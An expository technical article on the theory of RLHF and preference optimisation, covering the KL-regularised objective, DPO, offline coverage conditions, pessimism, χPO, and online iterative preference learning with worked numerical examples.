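# Iterative Preference Learning under a KL Constraint: Theory and Tests of Online RLHF

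## Learning from preferences while staying close to a starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two responses to the same request and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they marked. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Claude, Llama 2 and 3, Nemotron and Tülu 3 among the models trained with it.

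A developer can train a model on human preferences once, using a set of comparisons that is complete before training starts. Or the developer can work in rounds, training the model, letting the improved model write new responses, paying people to compare them, and training again. Working in rounds is slower and requires labellers to be available throughout. Since late 2023, theorists have tried to prove that it needs fewer labels in total, starting with Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Their proofs include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is part of real training but was left out of most earlier theory. This penalty changes which model is the best possible one.

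### From comparisons to a reward

The prompt, x, is the user's request, and the response, y, is the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this assignment a policy and write it π(y|x). Preference training starts from a reference policy, π0, usually a model already trained to follow instructions by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

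In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the learner acts next. Standard RLHF is simpler. The model answers a prompt from a dataset, the answer receives a reward, and the episode ends. Lambert points out that this one-step structure makes it a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who chooses among several slot machines and sees only the payoff of the one he plays. It is a contextual bandit because the prompt varies, and the whole response counts as a single action, whatever its length.

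The labels are comparisons, though, and an optimiser needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that a labeller picks the first of two responses with probability

P(y1 beats y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred 95% of the time. The preference model allows for noisy labellers, but not for preferences that fit no reward function. Since only reward differences matter, adding a constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change these probabilities.

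To estimate the reward, developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, attach a layer that outputs one number, and adjust the result until the recorded labels are as probable as possible. If y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l the loser, this means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the dataset. It is ordinary two-way classification. For a sense of scale, the developers of InstructGPT, the model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that came after, by Lambert's account.

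### The objective and its exact solution

With a reward in hand, the obvious next step would be to find the policy that earns the most of it. Developers do not quite do that. They maximise

J(π) = expected reward − β KL(π‖π0).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π0 rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π0.

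*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. Xiong and colleagues add the example of a safety reward, which a model can maximise by declining to answer anything.

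In practice the usual tool is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, subtracts β log(π/π0) from each one's score and nudges the policy toward what scored well. On paper the problem has an exact answer, and it takes only a few lines to find. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. Define

Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), summing over all responses, and π⋆(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

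Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one, so π⋆ is a legitimate policy. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Put that in place of the reward in J, and the π0 terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique maximiser. This policy, called the Gibbs policy, weights each response's probability under the starting model by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Any other policy π falls short of the optimal value by exactly β KL(π‖π⋆).

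Take one prompt with two possible responses. The good one has reward 1, but π0 gives it only 1% of the time. The other has reward 0 and gets the remaining 99%. The only unknown is p, the new probability of the good response, and the objective is

p − β [p log(p/0.01) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.99)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(p/(1 − p)) = log(0.01/0.99) + 1/β. The log-odds start at about −4.6, and training adds 1/β to them. At β = 1, the probability of the good response rises only to 2.7%. At β = 0.2 it reaches about 60%, and at β = 0.1 about 99.6%. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore reduces the rate of bad responses from about four in ten to about one in 220.

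The policy gives the good response only 60% of the time because of the KL penalty, not because training failed. At β = 0.2, a policy that always gave the good response would earn a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of 0.2 × log 100, about 0.92, for a net of 0.08. The 60% policy nets 0.18. If a 40% failure rate is unacceptable, that is a reason to use a smaller β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and Xiong and colleagues, who write η instead of β, fixed it at 0.1 in their experiments. These values are hard to compare across papers because the solution depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

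### Why the best policy is a random one

Ordinary bandit theory has no KL penalty, so its best policy always plays the best option. Early RLHF theory kept that standard. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) judge a learned reward by comparing the policy that always picks the top-scoring response with the policy that always picks the truly best one. Both policies are deterministic, whereas the Gibbs policy keeps some probability on every response that π0 could give. This is closer to how developers use language models, and it also changes the mathematics.

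Suppose two responses are equally likely under π0 and have rewards 0.50 and 0.51. The greedy policy always gives the second, but if the estimated gap is 0.02 too low, it always gives the first. The Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 gives the second 52.5% of the time, and the same error lowers that to 47.5%. Small errors in the reward therefore change the Gibbs policy only slightly, but they can completely reverse the greedy policy's choice.

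The penalty also limits how far the target can lie from the starting model. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then Z is at least 1, and π⋆ cannot multiply the probability of any response by more than exp(1/β). This factor is about 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. An excellent answer that π0 would produce once in a billion tries would still appear less than once in 45,000 tries under the optimal policy at β = 0.1. This limit can be seen as a safeguard or a handicap, but it means the learner only has to find the best reweighting of what π0 already does, rather than the best response in existence.

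### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the Gibbs policy also runs backwards. Given a policy, one can solve for the reward that would make it optimal:

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it drops out. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy π where π⋆ stood and maximise the likelihood of the labels directly. The loss for one comparison is

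−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x))).

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It uses the earlier reward-model loss with the policy's log-ratios in place of the reward, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. We can check the algebra with the two-response example. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy raised the probability of the good response from 1% to 60%, a log-ratio of 4.09, and lowered that of the bad one from 99% to 40%, a log-ratio of −0.91. The difference between the log-ratios is 5.0, and multiplying it by β gives 1, the reward gap in the original example.

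Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

The equivalence between DPO and the two-stage route holds for a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, and it does not add preference labels to the dataset. Xiong and colleagues argue that for DPO to converge to π⋆, the dataset would have to cover the whole space of prompts and responses, which no finite dataset does. In their recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from π0, but they expected users to reuse public datasets, where the responses may come from another model. For that case, they suggest first training the reference policy on the winning responses to reduce the mismatch.

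### Whose responses, and whose labels

DPO on a fixed dataset is the clearest example of one-shot training, also called offline training, in which all the labels exist before the first update. In iterative training, which the theory papers call batch online training, the developer alternates between updating the policy and collecting a new batch of labelled comparisons. Hybrid training starts with an existing dataset and then proceeds iteratively. Xiong and colleagues treat the hybrid as the realistic case and cite Llama 2, whose developers began with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture as they added 1.4 million new ones.

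*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "on-policy" for training on responses that the current model produced, and treats this separately from whether the data are fixed or still arriving. The two often go together, but PPO against a fixed reward model is on-policy without new human feedback. The current policy generates every response, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons scores them. For this reason, Xiong and colleagues class PPO with a fixed reward as offline learning, together with methods that generate many responses, filter them with a learned reward and train on those that remain.

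| Procedure | Who writes the responses | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Earlier models | People, before training |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | The current policy | A model of people's earlier labels |
| Iterative DPO with new labels | The current policy, often with a variant of it | People, in every round |
| Hybrid training | Earlier models, then the current policy | People, before training and in every round |

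New scores from an old reward model may well improve a policy, but they add no new observations of what people prefer, so a theorem about the number of human labels cannot count them as labels. This distinction is harder to see in experiments because a strong reward model often stands in for human labelers. Xiong and colleagues treat the reward model UltraRM-13B as the ground truth, so a new query to it counts as a new label, but a score from a second model fitted to UltraRM's earlier answers does not.

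Iterative procedures also differ in which model they use as the reference for the KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues use π0 in every round, whereas a concurrent version of iterative DPO by Hoang Tran uses the previous round's model. In the two-response example, with the true reward known and β = 0.2, the first round raises the probability of the good response from 1% to 60%. If the resulting model then becomes the reference, a second round adds another 5 to the log-odds and raises the probability to 99.6%, the same result as a single round at β = 0.1. After enough such rounds, π0 has almost no influence, and Xiong and colleagues regard the scheme as effectively maximising the reward without a KL penalty.

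### Where the question came from

People used RLHF before there was a theory that fit it. Lambert traces modern RLHF to two papers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play. In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* brought reward models and KL distances to language models.

The mathematics of learning from comparisons began with search engines. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, considers a company with K ways of ranking search results. Users cannot put a number on the quality of a ranking, but their clicks show which of two they prefer. In each round, the learner picks two options and sees the winner of a noisy comparison. Regret is the sum, over all rounds and both chosen options, of the amount by which the best option's probability of beating the chosen one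 exceeds one half. The paper's better algorithm has expected regret of order (K/ε) log T over T rounds, where ε is the best option's winning margin over the runner-up. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

A bound proportional to K, the number of options, is too large to be useful when the options are all the texts a model could write. Later work on preference-based reinforcement learning therefore assumed some structure in the reward, most simply that it is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. The difficulty of learning then grows with d rather than with the number of possible responses.

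Sample complexity, a measure closely related to regret, is the number of labelled comparisons that suffices to bring the final policy within a chosen distance ε of the optimum (this ε is an accuracy, not Yue and colleagues' winning margin). Regret counts every poor response along the way, so it suits a product that learns from its own users. For a developer who pays annotators and releases the model afterwards, sample complexity is more suitable because it counts only labels. A bound on regret usually yields one on sample complexity, because if the total shortfall over T rounds is R, at least one of the T policies is within R/T of the best.

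With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot collect more comparisons to fill gaps, so the theory depends on coverage, meaning how well the sampled responses represent those that the target policy would give. Even a million comparisons between mediocre answers provide little information about a good one that was never sampled. In the two-response example, a pair drawn from π0 contains both responses only about 2% of the time. Zhu and colleagues worked out what guarantees are possible for the greedy policy with such data, without a KL term.

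In a paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, Xiong and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry labels and linear reward of the earlier theory but replace the greedy target with J(π), so the policy to match is the Gibbs policy. They analyse offline, online and hybrid learning against that target. In this setup, the dispute between one-shot training and training in rounds is about how many labels each needs before J(π⋆) − J(π) falls below ε.

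## What a fixed preference dataset can guarantee

A developer with a fixed dataset fits a reward r̂ to the labels and then trains toward the Gibbs policy for r̂, written π̂. If r̂ matched the true reward r everywhere, π̂ would equal π⋆. Xiong and colleagues work out what the mismatch costs. For any comparator policy π, which can be π⋆ or a less ambitious target,

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − β KL(π‖π̂),

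where E_π is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π. To prove it, add and subtract r̂ under each policy. What remains is the difference between π and π̂ on the objective that has r̂ in place of r. Since π̂ is the exact maximiser of that objective, π falls short of it by β KL(π‖π̂).

The comparator error, E_π[r − r̂], is the average amount by which r̂ underrates the comparator's responses. The comparator doesn't depend on the labels, so this is an ordinary estimation error that shrinks as the dataset gains relevant comparisons. The learned-policy error, E_π̂[r̂ − r], is harder to control because the same labels determine both r̂ and π̂. Training moves π̂ toward responses with high estimated rewards, and those estimates are often high because r̂ overrates the responses.

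Suppose π0 gives many responses with equal probability, and all of them have the same true reward, so π0 is already optimal. Suppose r̂ is 0.2 too high for half of them and 0.2 too low for the other half. The error of r̂ then averages to zero under π0. But at β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy for r̂ samples from the overrated half 98% of the time, so the average error under that policy is 0.193. Subtracting the KL term, 0.133, leaves a shortfall of 0.060.

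### How uncertain each reward is

Xiong and colleagues bound these errors using the linear reward r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where the feature vector φ(x, y) has length at most 1 and the unknown weight vector θ has length at most B. A label then gives information only about the features that differ between the two responses. For example, if both responses in every pair are equally long, we cannot learn from the labels whether people like long answers.

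A d × d matrix, the feature-difference covariance matrix, keeps track of this information:

Σ = λI + the sum over all pairs of (φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2))(φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2))ᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, and the positive constant λ makes Σ invertible. For any difference in features z, the uncertainty width is

w(z) = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z).

Suppose the two features are length and accuracy, and λ = 1. If 9,999 pairs differ by one unit in length alone and three pairs differ by one unit in accuracy alone, Σ has 10,000 and 4 on its diagonal, so the width is 0.01 for a unit of length and 0.5 for a unit of accuracy. Another ten thousand pairs that differ only in length would leave the width for accuracy at 0.5. Σ does not depend on which response wins each comparison, so a developer who knew the features could compute the width before collecting any labels.

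The width is useful because it links old comparisons to new ones. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, two reward functions can disagree about z by at most w(z) times their total disagreement on the recorded pairs (measured through Σ). The maximum-likelihood fit comes close to the truth on those pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on any z is therefore at most κ w(z), where κ is of order

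√((d + log(1/δ))/c² + λB²), with c = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)).

The constant c is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of B. When one response is far better than the other, labellers almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. 1/c is about 5 when B = 1 and about 150 when B = 5.

### Pessimism

Pessimism means lowering the estimated reward wherever the data leave it uncertain. Zhu and colleagues had already used it for the greedy policy, and Xiong and colleagues adapt it to J. In the simpler version, they replace the fitted reward with

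r̂(x, y) = r_fit(x, y) − κ w(φ(x, y) − ν).

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the uncertainty must also be measured relative to a baseline. This baseline is the vector ν, typically the average feature vector of responses from π0.

With high probability, this lowered reward is at most the true reward for every response, with both measured relative to the baseline. The learned-policy error is then at most zero for any policy training produces, so it no longer matters that r̂ and π̂ come from the same labels. However, the comparator error can be as large as 2κ times the comparator's width.

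Xiong and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers this per-response penalty, which they call Option II, and a penalty on the policy as a whole, Option I. For any comparator π in the class of Gibbs policies, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Option I: J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2κ w(E_π[φ(x, y)] − ν)
- Option II: J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2κ E_π[w(φ(x, y) − ν)] − β KL(π‖π̂)

Option I averages the features before taking the width, so opposite deviations from the baseline cancel. Suppose the comparator's responses are one unit above the baseline in accuracy half the time and one unit below it the other half. With the matrix from the example, the width is 0 under Option I and 0.5 under Option II. Under Option I, if ν is π0's average feature vector, the bound is zero at π = π0, so with the same probability π̂ is at least as good as π0, whatever the dataset contains.

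The drawback of Option I is that its penalty depends on an average over all prompts and responses, so it can't be split into the per-response scores that PPO needs. With Option II, the developer subtracts a penalty from each response's reward and runs PPO as usual.

Option II also fits into DPO. Write Γ(x, y) for the penalty κ w(φ(x, y) − ν). Solving the Gibbs formula for the fitted reward now gives Γ plus the usual log-ratio term, and the loss for one comparison becomes

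−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x)) + Γ(x, y_w) − Γ(x, y_l)).

If the winner is the more uncertain response, the extra margin accounts for part of the preference and the policy moves less. In the earlier example with two responses, π0 gives the good one 1% of the time and the reward gap is 1. If Γ is 0.5 for the good response and 0.1 for the other, the margin accounts for 0.4 of that gap and leaves 0.6 for the policy. At β = 0.2, the good response's probability then rises to 17% instead of 60%. The caution was a mistake in this case, but the learner could not have detected that from the dataset.

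It is much less clear how to compute Γ for a neural network, which has no fixed list of features. Xiong and colleagues call this an open problem and point to a heuristic from Coste and colleagues, who train five reward models independently and subtract a multiple of the variance in the models' scores from the average. Doing so significantly reduced over-optimisation, in which a policy's estimated reward keeps rising while its true quality falls, but Theorem 1 does not cover this heuristic.

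### Covering one policy or every policy

The number of labels needed under Theorem 1 depends on how fast the width shrinks. Xiong and colleagues consider datasets that satisfy single-policy coverage, meaning that information about one direction, the difference between the average features of π⋆ and those of the baseline policy, grows at least in proportion to the dataset's size n. Under Option I, the width at π⋆ then falls as 1/√n, and the number of labels needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε² (later analyses use the KL term to get 1/ε). This holds even if the dataset is nearly useless for judging other policies, because pessimism keeps the learner away from them.

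Global coverage requires the dataset to represent every policy that training could produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a constant C_glo that π(y|x)/π0(y|x) never exceeds, for any policy, prompt or response. One possible policy always gives the response that π0 is least likely to give, so C_glo must be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. For a language model, global coverage taken literally therefore holds only with a constant too large for the guarantee to be useful. Assumptions about features, like the linear reward above, are one way to make the requirement less demanding.

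A common measure of coverage for a single policy π is C(π), the average of π(y|x)/π0(y|x) over responses drawn from π. In the two-response example, C is 1 for π0, about 36 for the optimal policy at β = 0.2, and 100 for the policy that always gives the good response.

### Why DPO needs the stronger condition

Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs global coverage, while fitting a reward model and then optimising against it does not. They assume that DPO's implied reward is accurate on average over responses from π0, and construct a case with three responses, of which π0 gives only two. Suppose the implied reward is 0.01 too low for both. At β = 0.1, their probabilities under the trained policy add up to exp(−0.1), or about 90%. The other 10% goes to the response that π0 never gives, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is −∞.

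A real language model gives every string some probability, so the infinity is an idealisation. But even if π0 gave the missing response probability 10^−50, the 10% placed on that response would lower J by about 1.07, more than the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. More labels from the same source would not fix this, because the DPO loss does not constrain the policy on responses that the source never produces. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a closely related method with a different loss, fails on the same kind of example.

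The two-stage route avoids this failure if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The trained policy does at least as well as π0 on the learned objective, so its KL divergence from π0 is at most 2R/β. The dataset therefore only has to cover policies within that distance, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage. If s² is the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from π0, and C_loc is the largest probability ratio among the nearby policies, the shortfall is at most of order C_loc s for the two-stage route and C_glo s for DPO.

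This comparison assumes that scores are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that with unbounded scores, their counterexample would make the two-stage route fail as well. They defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise reward-model scores, whereas the reward implied by a DPO policy has no natural bound. They also note that C_loc is always finite but can be exponentially large, because a policy with a modest KL divergence from π0 can still make a few responses far more likely than π0 does.

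In the title of Song and colleagues' paper, "online data" means new responses without new human labels. The KL penalty is an average over the current policy's own responses, so the policy has to generate some during training. Methods that do this and methods that train only on the fixed dataset both count as offline learning, because neither collects new labels. The gap between them is a reason to sample from the current policy, but it isn't evidence that a second round of labelling would help. Song and colleagues leave methods that collect new labels, including the one by Xiong and colleagues, to future work.

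Song and colleagues' fix for DPO, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled responses. They tested it on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge. HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence from the reference policy of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO.

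### A different penalty

Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for the two-stage route, because the KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, agree that the penalty is too weak and conclude that one-shot training needs a different one.

The KL penalty depends only on the logarithm of π/π0, so when rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can still multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which equals C(π) up to constants and so depends on the ratio itself. With both penalties, the factor is at most of order 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1.

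They chose this divergence because it bounds the learned-policy error. If the estimated reward differences have a typical error of s on pairs from π0, then by Cauchy-Schwarz the average error under any other policy π is at most of order s√C(π). The new penalty, β C(π), grows faster than this bound as π moves away from π0, so the error minus the penalty is at most of order s²/β, whichever policy training produces. The penalty is again a form of pessimism, but it doesn't require computing an uncertainty width.

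The resulting algorithm, χ² preference optimisation (χPO), is a small change to DPO. It replaces log(π/π0) in the DPO loss with π/π0 + log(π/π0), and clips the difference between the winning and losing responses' values. The logarithm is still needed because the χ² penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, which invalidates the substitution that removes the reward from the loss.

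For a finite class of policies that contains the regularised optimum, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO comes within order

V exp(2R) √(C(π) log(N/δ)/n)

of the expected reward of any comparator π, if β is well chosen. N is the number of policies in the class, R is the largest possible reward, and V is a limit on the differences in implied reward. The bound contains the comparator's own coverage instead of the worst coverage in the class, and it does not require a linear reward. However, it concerns plain expected reward, without the KL term in J, so it is not directly comparable with Theorem 1. The best β also depends on C(π), which the developer does not know, and a default choice replaces √C(π) with C(π). The result needs the Bradley-Terry model too. Huang and colleagues prove that under general preferences, which may be cyclic, no offline algorithm can have a guarantee based on single-policy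 coverage.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the difference from DPO. Half of the time, π0 gives a decent response with reward 0.5, and nearly all the rest of the time it gives a worthless one with reward 0. Two other responses are very rare. One is excellent, with reward 1, and the other is worthless, but the learner does not know which is which. If there are 1,000 comparisons and each rare response has a probability of one in 2,000, about 14% of datasets contain neither. In those datasets, the labels don't show which rare response is better, and the fitted reward may favour the worthless one.

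If it does, DPO at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. The decent response drops from 50% under π0 to 4%, even though it tended to win its comparisons. At the same β, χPO gives the decent response more than 99% of the time. A larger β makes DPO give the worthless response less often but also keeps it closer to the poor responses of π0. DPO does best at a β of about 0.15, where it still gives a worthless response 6% of the time.

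Huang and colleagues also compared the two methods on TL;DR, using a model with one billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With one pass over the data at β = 0.05, which Huang and colleagues consider the standard setup for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO helps when training runs too long or the penalty is too small, so a developer who has tuned DPO carefully may gain little from it.

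Another proposed fix adds to the DPO loss an imitation term that rewards the policy for keeping responses from π0 likely. Several groups proved single-policy guarantees for this method, but their proofs require a convex class of policies, and language models do not form one. Huang and colleagues show that without convexity, the method fails on the same kind of example as DPO.

### What the upper bounds leave open

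Theorem 1 and the χPO guarantee are upper bounds, so they give a number of labels that is enough. A larger number for one-shot training than for training in rounds might only mean that nobody has found a better proof or algorithm. The counterexample by Song and colleagues shows a real failure, but only of particular losses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) summarises it as a result about offline DPO, which needs global coverage to turn a small loss under the reference policy into a performance guarantee. Pessimistic methods and χPO can do more with the same dataset.

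The example with two rare responses comes closer to showing a limit on all one-shot methods. When neither response appears in the dataset, no algorithm can determine which one is excellent, whereas a learner that could request new labels would have people compare the two. But missing the excellent response lowers J only slightly. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response only 13% of the time, and a policy that avoids both rare responses scores only 0.014 below the optimum. Proving that one-shot training must do worse on J would require finding problems where every algorithm with a fixed dataset needs more labels than one that can collect new comparisons.

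## Collecting new preferences with deliberate exploration

A learner that can request new labels must still choose which responses to generate, and if it relies only on its reward estimate, it is unlikely to try responses that the estimate underrates. Xiong and colleagues address this by using one policy to exploit what has been learned from the labels and another to explore where the reward is still uncertain.

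Their algorithm, Online Iterative GSHF (Gibbs sampling from human feedback), runs for T rounds with m comparisons in each. It can begin with an existing dataset or with none. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the reward to all the labels collected so far by maximum likelihood, without pessimism.
2. Compute the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward. This policy, the "main agent", is the current best guess at π⋆.
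3. Choose another policy, the "enhancer", to write the responses that people will compare with the main agent's.
4. Draw m prompts, sample one response from each policy for every prompt, and have people label the m pairs.

After the last round, the developer uses a validation set to pick the best of the T main agents. The enhancer's responses don't need to be good, because the developer uses it only to make the comparisons informative and never releases it.

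Xiong and colleagues give two ways to choose the enhancer. In Option I, it is a fixed reference policy, usually π0. This is simple, but the dataset must already be informative about how π⋆ differs from that policy.

Option II needs no existing dataset. The enhancer is the policy that differs from the main agent in the ways that past comparisons have measured least well. For a single prompt, let z be the difference between the average features of a candidate policy π′ and those of the main agent π_t. The enhancer maximises the uncertainty width w(z), computed from the covariance matrix of all earlier comparisons, subject to

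β KL(π′‖π_t) ≤ κ w(z).

The left side is the penalty for moving away from the main agent. The right side is the largest error in the fitted reward that such a move could reveal. In the earlier example with two features, the width was 0.01 for a unit of length and 0.5 for a unit of accuracy. With κ = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy whose responses differ from the main agent's by one unit of accuracy can have a KL divergence from it of up to 5. For a policy that differs by one unit of length, the limit is 0.1, so the new comparisons will mostly be between responses that differ in accuracy.

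The width is again unavailable for neural networks, so Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes for this enhancer. Claude's developers paired versions of a model saved at different points in training, and Llama 2's developers also varied the sampling temperature. Another substitute is best-of-n sampling, in which the enhancer draws n responses from the main agent and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent is then at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. These methods make the two responses differ, but they do not target what the labels have left uncertain, so the guarantee for Option II does not cover them.

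### Why the uncertainty runs out

The proof for Option II starts from the earlier formula for the shortfall of a Gibbs policy. With a linear reward, the comparator error and the learned-policy error combine into a single error on z⋆, the difference between the average features of π⋆ and those of the main agent. That error is at most κ w(z⋆) with high probability, so

0 ≤ J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ κ w(z⋆) − β KL(π⋆‖π_t).

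Rearranging gives β KL(π⋆‖π_t) ≤ κ w(z⋆), so the optimal policy satisfies the constraint on the enhancer and is always among the candidates, although the learner cannot tell which candidate it is. Since the enhancer has the largest width of any candidate, the main agent's shortfall is at most κ times the enhancer's width. People then label pairs from these two policies, which reduces this width.

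The remaining step is to show that the width w(z) cannot stay large. Adding a comparison with feature difference z multiplies the determinant of the covariance matrix by 1 + w(z)². In the two-feature example, the determinant is 10,000 × 4 = 40,000. Adding one more pair that differs in accuracy raises it to 50,000, a factor of 1 + 0.5², while adding one that differs in length raises it only to 40,004.

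Because the features have bounded length, n comparisons can increase the determinant by a factor of at most order (n/d)^d. If every comparison had a large width, the determinant would grow exponentially, so most comparisons must have a small width. This elliptical potential argument extends to nonlinear reward functions through the eluder dimension, which measures how often functions in a class can fit all past data and still mispredict a new comparison.

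Xiong and colleagues apply the argument to whole rounds. If each round contributed only one comparison's worth of information, about d log T rounds would be enough to guarantee that in at least one of them the enhancer's width is no more than a constant. Each round actually contributes m comparisons, which divides the width by √m. Since κ is of order √d/c, ignoring logarithms, the main agent's shortfall in that round is of order √(d/(c²m)). Theorem 3 sets the batch size to m = d/(c²ε²), which makes the shortfall of order ε. The total number of labels is then of order

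d²/(c²ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

The number of rounds depends on d but not on ε. For d = 10 it is about 36, whether the target accuracy is 0.1 or 0.001, and the extra accuracy comes from larger batches. This suits a developer who can retrain the model only occasionally. Xiong and colleagues also analyse the case of one comparison per round and find that the total regret over T rounds is of order (d/c)√T. Reaching accuracy ε then takes the same number of labels as with large batches, but the developer has to update the model after every label.

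Coverage does not appear in Theorem 3. This matters because PPO can take a policy to a KL divergence of more than 25 from its starting point, a figure that Xiong and colleagues cite from work on Claude. By Jensen's inequality, the coverage measure C(π) is at least exp(KL), or about 70 billion at a divergence of 25, so a one-shot guarantee that grows with C(π) is useless for such a policy.

Theorem 3 guarantees only that some round, not necessarily the last, has a good main agent, and its label total excludes the labels a developer would use to find that round. In the version with one comparison per round, the bound covers the sum over all rounds, so a main agent picked at random does well on average.

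Theorem 3 shows the value of choosing responses deliberately, but it does not show that learning from one round before starting the next reduces the number of labels needed. The width does not depend on which response wins, so a developer who could write any response at will could plan every comparison in advance. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result on the design of experiments, some plan with n comparisons brings every width down to order √(d/n), which again leads to d²/(c²ε²) labels. Working in rounds helps by narrowing the choice to policies that could still be optimal given the labels so far.

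### Starting from a good dataset

Theorem 2 covers Option I, in which the enhancer is the reference policy. Each new pair compares the main agent with that policy, so the new labels directly limit the learned-policy error, without any need for pessimism. What remains is the comparator error for π⋆. With high probability, some round satisfies

J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≲ √(d/(c²m)) + κ w(E_π⋆[φ] − E_ref[φ]),

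where E_ref is the average under the reference policy, ≲ leaves out constants and logarithms, and the width includes both the old and the new comparisons. (The full statement also subtracts a KL term.)

Xiong and colleagues argue that the new comparisons should reduce this width considerably. As the main agent approaches π⋆, pairs of its responses with the reference policy's increasingly resemble the pairs that would be most informative about π⋆. This is plausible, but it is not part of their explicit rate. To get a number of labels, they replace the width with its value on the old dataset alone, and they acknowledge that this completely ignores the coverage gained online. If the old and new datasets are about the same size, as they were for Llama 2, the number of labels is of order

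(d² + d C_cov²)/(c²ε²),

where C_cov is larger when the old dataset is less informative about the difference between π⋆ and the reference policy.

Up to constants, the explicit bound is the pessimistic one-shot bound from Theorem 1 plus a term for the new labels, so it cannot show that hybrid training needs fewer labels than one-shot training. Xiong and colleagues have not proved that collecting more labels helps under Option I. The argument that it does relies on what probably happens to the width.

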